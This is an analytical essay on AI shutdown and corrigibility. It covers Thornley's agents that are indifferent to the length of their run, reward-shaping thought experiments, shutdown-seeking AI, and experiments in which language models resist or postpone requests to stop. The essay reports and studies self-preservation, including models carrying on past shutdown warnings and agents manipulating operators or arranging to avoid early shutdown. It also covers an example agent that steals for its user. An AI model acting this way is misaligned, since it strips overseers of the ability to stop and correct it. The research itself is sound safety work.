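Thorstad also describes a kind of conditional preference that is easy to confuse with Williams's. On a walk, his dog picks up something disgusting, then drops it when he asks. The dog would rather eat it but, on condition that he has told it to drop the thing, would rather not. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running but, on condition that its operators ask it to stop, prefer to stop. This preference is conditional on a request, not on living, and it ranks stopping above running, so it helps settle whether the agent keeps running.

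Alternatively, the request may change only what the agent believes. Thorstad thinks an agent would have reason to treat the request as evidence that continuing to run could end in catastrophe. Suppose an agent that wants people to be well off values the result it expects from running at 10 and stopping at 0. After an urgent request, it thinks running has a 20% chance of causing a disaster worth −100. Running is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100, or −12, so the agent stops, although its desire hasn't changed. An agent that cared only about paperclips might learn the same thing and keep running.

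### Adding a constant to the reward

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and learns to act in ways that bring more reward. Suppose a cleaning robot can run for up to ten steps but can end the run at any point, after which it gets no further reward. If each step brings a reward of −1, ten steps bring −10 and stopping at once brings 0, so the robot learns to stop at once. If the programmer adds 2 to the reward for every step, ten steps bring +10, and the robot learns to keep going.

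The change adds 2*n* points to every run of *n* steps, whatever the robot does, so it doesn't affect how the robot ranks runs of equal length. Suppose one ten-step run leaves the floor cleaner than another and earns 3 extra points. The two runs score −7 and −10 before the change and 13 and 10 after it. Even if later rewards count for less, the gain depends only on the number of steps. So the programmer has changed whether the robot prefers to keep running, but not which jobs it prefers to do in a given time.

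Adding 2 to the reward for each running step resembles adding a constant to the value of every life, except that longer runs gain more. We can't tell from the rewards whether the robot likes running or dislikes being off, because the programmer could instead have left the running steps at −1 and given the robot −2 for each of the ten steps it missed by stopping early. Stopping after *n* steps would then bring −*n* − 2(10 − *n*), or *n* − 20, compared with *n* under the first scheme. The difference is always 20, so the robot's choices would be the same.

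An agent that is penalized for running looks for a way to stop. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an agent, from a 2016 paper by Jarryd Martin and colleagues, that gets a negative reward everywhere except in a shutdown state, where it gets zero. If it knows its environment and acts optimally, it will shut down immediately if it can, which makes it fairly safe but means it does no useful work.

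If every training run lasts exactly ten steps, the robot learns the same behavior with or without the extra 2, so training doesn't determine what it will do when it first discovers that it can stop early. Thorstad explains a result that Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) proved about such cases. Suppose a set of rewards would lead a sufficiently far-sighted agent to shut down in a new situation. If we swap the reward for being off with the reward for some state the agent can keep returning to, the agent will no longer prefer to shut down. Krakovna and Kramar assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any set of rewards that fits its training. So the more such states there are, the less likely the agent is to shut down.

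Thorstad rejects the assumption, arguing that leading AI systems carry over what they have learned to new cases, just as someone who has learned not to steal goats doesn't need a separate lesson about stealing an unattended albino snake. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar objection to related work by Alexander Turner and colleagues, arguing that we learn little about how an agent will behave by rearranging its values on paper. Thorstad's reply seems good for a system that has received many requests to stop during training, but the cleaning robot has had no experience of anything like stopping early.

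### Agents that compare only lives of equal length

The philosopher Elliott Thornley wants to build agents that don't care when they shut down. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves theorems suggesting that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent a shutdown button from being pressed, or try to get it pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so. One of the conditions is that the agent's preferences are complete. An agent with complete preferences can be neutral about shutdown only if it ranks a short run and a long run exactly equally, and the slightest improvement to either would make the agent prefer that one.

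Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes agents with incomplete preferences. He calls a possible "life" of an agent a trajectory, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. His agents have preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. They don't prefer a longer trajectory to a shorter one, however much the longer one is improved.

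Suppose such an agent has to choose between these two options:

| | Value if shutdown comes early | Value if shutdown comes late | Chance of late shutdown | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 2 | 6 | 50% | 4 |
| Option B | 1 | 5 | 90% | 4.6 |

An agent that maximises expected utility chooses B because it makes the longer and more valuable life much more likely. Thornley's agent chooses A, which is better whether shutdown comes early or late.

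Thornley needs a further principle to show that an agent with no preference about length won't choose at random here. He imagines an ice cream shop where a wheel determines which free flavor each customer gets. If a customer has no preference between any of the flavors, she won't bribe the server to make one of them more likely. Option B is like the bribe, because it leaves the agent with 1 less whether shutdown comes early or late, and gives it only a better chance of a late shutdown in return. Resisting shutdown nearly always takes time or energy that an agent could use to pursue its goal, so Thornley concludes that his agents would almost never resist.

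Often neither option is better at both lengths. For example, an agent managing someone's money can either earn $1 now and nothing later, or earn nothing now and $3 later. The first option is better if shutdown comes early, and the second is better if it comes late. Under Thornley's further conditions, and with suitable scales, the agent adds up the values at each length and ignores how likely each length is. The first option scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the second scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent chooses the second. It behaves like a person who is certain that nothing she does can affect her chance of dying at any moment, though it may know that it can affect when it shuts down.

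Luper thought that people whose desires were all conditional on being alive would be only half committed to their projects. Thornley's agent seems to be a counterexample, because it has no stake in its own survival but will still give up money now for a project that pays later.

The agent's preferences are the clearest example so far of preferences that are conditional on living. What it prefers can even be existence-independent. A paperclip agent of Thornley's kind wants more paperclips, which will still exist after shutdown, but it wants them only given a particular length of life, like the farmer who wants his family to keep the farm for as long as he lives.

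But Thornley's agent differs slightly from the woman who looks forward to breakfast. She wants a good breakfast on any day she is alive that morning, whereas the agent's preferences are conditional on its living for an exact number of days. Suppose each can have five days with excellent breakfasts or ten days with poor ones. The woman may prefer the shorter life, because its breakfasts are better on the days that both lives contain. The agent has no preference between the two lives, because they differ in length.

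### Objections to Thornley's agents

An agent that ignores its chance of survival can be reckless. In Thornley's example, an agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and will earn another $100 if it is still running afterwards. Its chance of still running is 99% if it works and 1% if it steals. On average, working earns $100 and stealing earns $3. The agent steals anyway, because stealing earns a dollar more whether the agent is shut down or keeps running. Thornley replies that the agent will at least let its operators switch it off, and they can then retrain it to avoid stealing.

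Thorstad thinks the loss of performance is too large to ignore. He describes an agent that moves around a small grid collecting coins. Each run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button, which adds three more. An ordinary agent will often press the button, because it can then collect more coins. Thornley's agent presses it about half the time, and would do so even if the longer run offered a thousand coins. Thorstad compares this agent to a man who argues that he will be better off not having paid his taxes, whether or not he ends up in jail, and who overlooks that paying them makes jail less likely.

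Thornley discusses James Joyce's similar case of paying a shady character to protect a parked car. The owner should pay, because she would rather lose $10 than have her windshield smashed. Thornley's agent has no such preference between a long run and a short one, so he denies that it makes the mistake an owner would make by refusing to pay. This seems right, but the people who use the agent probably want more coins, so Thorstad's complaint that it is less useful still stands.

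Another of Thornley's examples shows that preferences conditional on length can still give an agent a reason to influence length. An agent is waiting for news. As things stand, it has a 50% chance of earning $2 and shutting down late, a 40% chance of earning $2 and shutting down early, and a 10% chance of earning $5 and shutting down late. By making arrangements in advance, it can reduce the chance of early shutdown to 10% and raise the chance of earning $5 to 40%.

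The arrangements don't change what the agent earns if shutdown comes early. But if shutdown comes late, they raise its average earnings from $2.50 to about $3.33, because more of the late shutdowns are now profitable. So the agent makes the arrangements, which reduces its chance of an early shutdown even though it doesn't prefer long lives to short ones. Thornley thinks this is unlikely to matter much in practice, because the agent must be able to bind itself in advance and doing so would usually be costly. Still, the result should surprise anyone who assumes that conditional preferences can never bear on whether to go on.

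*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes that an agent's preferences about its task and its preferences about shutdown should not depend on each other. This alone wouldn't make the agent neutral about shutdown. It could rank its tasks in the same order whether or not it was shut down, and still strongly prefer to stay on whatever its task.

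### Training agents not to care

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) tests a way of training such agents. The training gives an agent less reward if it repeatedly chooses runs of the same length, so the agent learns to vary the length while still pursuing its goal within each run. Thornley reports that this worked well with simple agents.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to more complex agents and to two language models, Qwen and Llama. According to an online summary of the same name, the new agents were 11% or 18% more useful than conventionally trained agents, depending on the learning method. But this measure compares what an agent achieves with the most it could have achieved in a run of that length, so it doesn't penalize an agent for passing up longer runs, the behavior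 Thorstad objects to.

The researchers also put the language models in an unfamiliar situation where they could give something up to influence when shutdown happened. Before the training, Qwen did so with an average probability of 0.62 and Llama with an average probability of 0.42. Afterwards, Qwen's figure was 0.30 and Llama's was 0.23. The share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the most likely choice fell from 59% to about 1% for Qwen and from 53% to about 0% for Llama.

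These are large reductions, but Thornley's theory predicts that a fully neutral agent would never accept such a loss. A model that still accepts it with a probability of 0.30 has at most part of the disposition he describes. We also can't tell from the figures why the untrained models accepted it so often. They may have preferred longer runs for their own sake, or for what they could do during them.

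### An agent that wants to stop

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. They argue that reinforcement learning could produce such systems, which would avoid some of the dangers Bostrom describes and act as trip wires for dangerous abilities. For example, if a system shuts itself down in a way its designers thought impossible, they learn what it can do before a system with a worse goal does something similar.

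The desire to be shut down is a negative categorical desire, like an unconditional aversion to pain, but it gives an agent a reason to shut down even when continuing to run carries no penalty. Goldstein and Robinson's system has this desire. The cleaning robot that loses a point at every step also shuts down as soon as it can, but it would have no reason to if the steps carried no penalty.

Even a desire to stop can give a system a temporary reason to keep running. If its operators promise to switch it off once it finishes a report, it has a reason to stay on and write it. It could also try to get switched off sooner by manipulating the operators or behaving so badly that they had to act. Nate Soares and colleagues had raised the problem of manipulation, which Goldstein and Robinson think they can overcome. Much may depend on whether doing useful work is the quickest way for the system to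 get switched off.

### What language models do when told to stop

The four kinds of agent discussed so far are mostly thought experiments with stipulated preferences. Language models now work as agents, but we have to infer any preferences they have from what they do and the reasons they state.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested how seven models respond when asked to stop in the middle of a task. They took 50 tasks or recorded sessions from each of two programming benchmarks and a set of real conversations with software developers. In each of 63,000 tests, they inserted one of six shutdown messages at one of ten points. A model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check that the message came from a trusted operator.

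Most models nearly always stopped. The overall rate of non-compliance was 0.8% on the first benchmark, 3.6% on the second and 1.4% on the developers' conversations. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any model, 11.7% on the second benchmark, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three.

When the researchers removed the means of checking who had sent the message, the rates were often much higher. Qwen's rose to 47.5% on the second benchmark, and Fable 5's rose from 0% to 23%. A model that carries on may therefore doubt that the message is genuine. Stopping is also ambiguous. In a separate test, the researchers hid shutdown requests in files that the models read as part of their work, where the right response was to ignore them. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Qwen in none. Gemini may have stopped because it generally tends to follow instructions, so its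 stopping is little evidence of whether it prefers to go on.

An earlier experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) found much more resistance to shutdown. According to Thorstad, they gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, managed to carry on between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction said that shutdown took priority over everything else, Grok 4's figure fell to 2%.

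Thorstad doesn't find the original result surprising, since the researchers had told the models to complete a task that shutdown would interrupt. He adds that this was a single study of a single task, and that most of the difficulty came from one model.

### A wish to continue or a task to finish?

The paperclip agent keeps running so that it can make paperclips, and a language model might similarly keep running because it hasn't finished its assigned task. This is different from wanting to keep running regardless of what there is to do. Some of the evidence suggests that language models keep running to finish the task.

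In Biyani and colleagues' tests, non-compliance was lowest on all three collections when the message said that the team that had requested the work had cancelled it. Cancelling the task should make a model readier to stop if it was carrying on for the sake of the task, but not if it was carrying on because it wanted to keep running. The father likewise loses a reason to live when he learns that his daughter will do equally well without him. But the wording may matter as much as the task. On the developers' conversations, the rate of non-compliance was 0.3% when the task was cancelled and 0.4% when a human overseer ordered an emergency halt, although the order to halt didn't make the task pointless.

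In the reasons they give, the models also mention work more than survival. Depending on the collection, 12% to 26% of the responses that didn't comply put the task first, and 5% to 14% claimed that it was nearly finished. One model, Kimi K3, confirmed that the request was genuine but, like a writer who wants to live long enough to post her manuscript, asked to postpone stopping because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted".

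Biyani and colleagues don't report a wish to go on existing as a separate reason, though 8% to 17% of the responses fall into a mixed group of other reasons. On the first benchmark, more than half of the responses gave no reason. Biyani and colleagues caution that stated reasons don't establish what motivated a model.

The timing of the requests does not settle the matter either. On the first benchmark, non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the start of the work to 1.2% near the end, as we might expect if models want to finish what they have nearly completed. On the second, it peaked at 4.5% around the middle and then fell to 1.9%. Much of the early resistance on the second benchmark came from Qwen, which often described the requests as suspicious.

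The strongest evidence comes from a reply to Schlatter and colleagues by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Thorstad reports that three leading models completely stopped resisting shutdown when the instructions made clear how to allow it. They also stopped when told that they were being shut down so that they could be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. That explanation would hardly reassure a person who wanted to live. However, it may have worked only because it made the instruction clearer, so it doesn't prove that the models cared about the task.

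A better test would compare three situations. In the first, nobody else will finish the task if the model stops. In the second, another system will finish it just as well. In the third, the task is complete and the model can keep running only by giving up something minor. A model that prefers to keep running only for the sake of the task should resist shutdown, if at all, only in the first situation, whereas a model that prefers to keep running regardless of the task should resist in all three. Biyani and colleagues did not tell a model in any of their six messages that another system would take over its work.

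They also tested only goals that the models received as part of the task. A model might have acquired other goals in training and might pursue those differently. It might also behave differently if it suspects a test. Two other language models judged how likely each transcript was to be a test. Their average scores were about 0.95 and 0.98 for the benchmark transcripts and 0.79 for the developers' conversations.

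### Do language models have desires?

Some philosophers would say that a language model can't have a conditional desire because it has no desires at all. But Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne report that Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever regard sufficiently sophisticated AI systems, including current language models, as full cognitive agents with beliefs, desires and intentions.

Thornley avoids the question by defining preference in terms of choice. On his definition, an agent prefers one option to another if it would always choose the first, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. He doesn't claim that preference in the ordinary sense is only this. Whether it is doesn't matter for his purposes, because people who want to be able to switch an agent off care about what it does.

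On the action-based theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. A model that kept repairing software after being asked to stop might count as wanting to repair it. But the disposition would have to be fairly stable, and small changes of wording can alter what these models do. Qwen's non-compliance rate on the developers' conversations was 6.1% overall, but 18.2% when the message simply told it to stop. People are also sensitive to how a request is phrased, but we would hesitate to say that a man cared about his work if he kept working only when his manager phrased things a certain way.

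If desires have to be "warm", as Ben Bradley suggests, dispositions to act won't be enough to show that a model has them. We could ask a model how it feels about stopping, as we might ask Bert how he feels about being alive, but its answer would be weaker evidence than his. A model learns from a vast amount of writing by people who want to live, so it could produce a moving account of wishing to continue whether or not it had that wish.

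We can still apply part of Williams's distinction without settling any of this. An agent may or may not have preferences, in Thornley's sense, between running and stopping. But, as with Bert, its choices may not show which of its preferences gives it a reason to continue.

### What counts as staying alive?

People usually know what it means to be alive on Saturday. With a language model, we might mean that a particular instance is running, which is a single process handling a single session, or that the model's weights still exist. The weights are the numbers produced by training, and a company can keep them on a disk or use them to run thousands of instances at once. Further training changes the weights, and we could reasonably disagree about whether the retrained model is the old one.

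Whether an AI agent's preference is conditional on living can depend on what counts as being alive for that agent. Suppose an assistant prefers to answer users' questions on Saturday if it is alive then. On Friday the company ends every session but keeps the weights. If being alive means running, the condition fails and the preference is cancelled. If being alive means that the weights exist, the condition holds, but the preference is frustrated because the assistant can't answer questions unless it is running. On the second reading, the preference gives the assistant a reason to want the company to keep running it.

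Biyani and colleagues tested all seven models on the same recorded conversations with developers, so the models were generally taking over work they hadn't begun. An instance might exist just long enough to read the conversation and reply to the request to stop, and agreeing didn't permanently shut anything down. It is hard to say what such an instance could want if it wanted to stay alive.

The same question arises for Goldstein and Robinson's system, which wants to be shut down. If it wants its present instance to end, that desire is satisfied whenever a session finishes. If it wants never to run again, it has a reason to try to keep the stored weights and every copy of them from being run, which is a much more ambitious project.

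Thornley can partly choose the answer for his agents, because he defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal. In one of his examples, a robot that collects trash can cross a busy road at once or wait for a gap in the traffic. It expects the shutdown signal at the fifth step whatever it does. If it crosses at once, it has an even chance of earning 4 points or being wrecked and earning none, an average of 2. Waiting earns 3 for certain, so the robot waits. It has no preference about when the signal comes, but it prefers to stay in working order until then. Its preferences are conditional on the time of shutdown, not on survival in the everyday sense.

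The paperclip agent can pursue its goal without settling which of these things counts as itself. Thornley says that copying an AI agent is as easy as copying and pasting a long list of numbers. A copy would make paperclips just as well. Retraining could be worse for the agent's goal than being switched off. Suppose the warehouse has a 30% chance of filling up if the operators switch the agent off, but only a 5% chance if they retrain it to recycle paperclips. The agent would then prefer to be switched off, even if the retrained system would still be the same agent.
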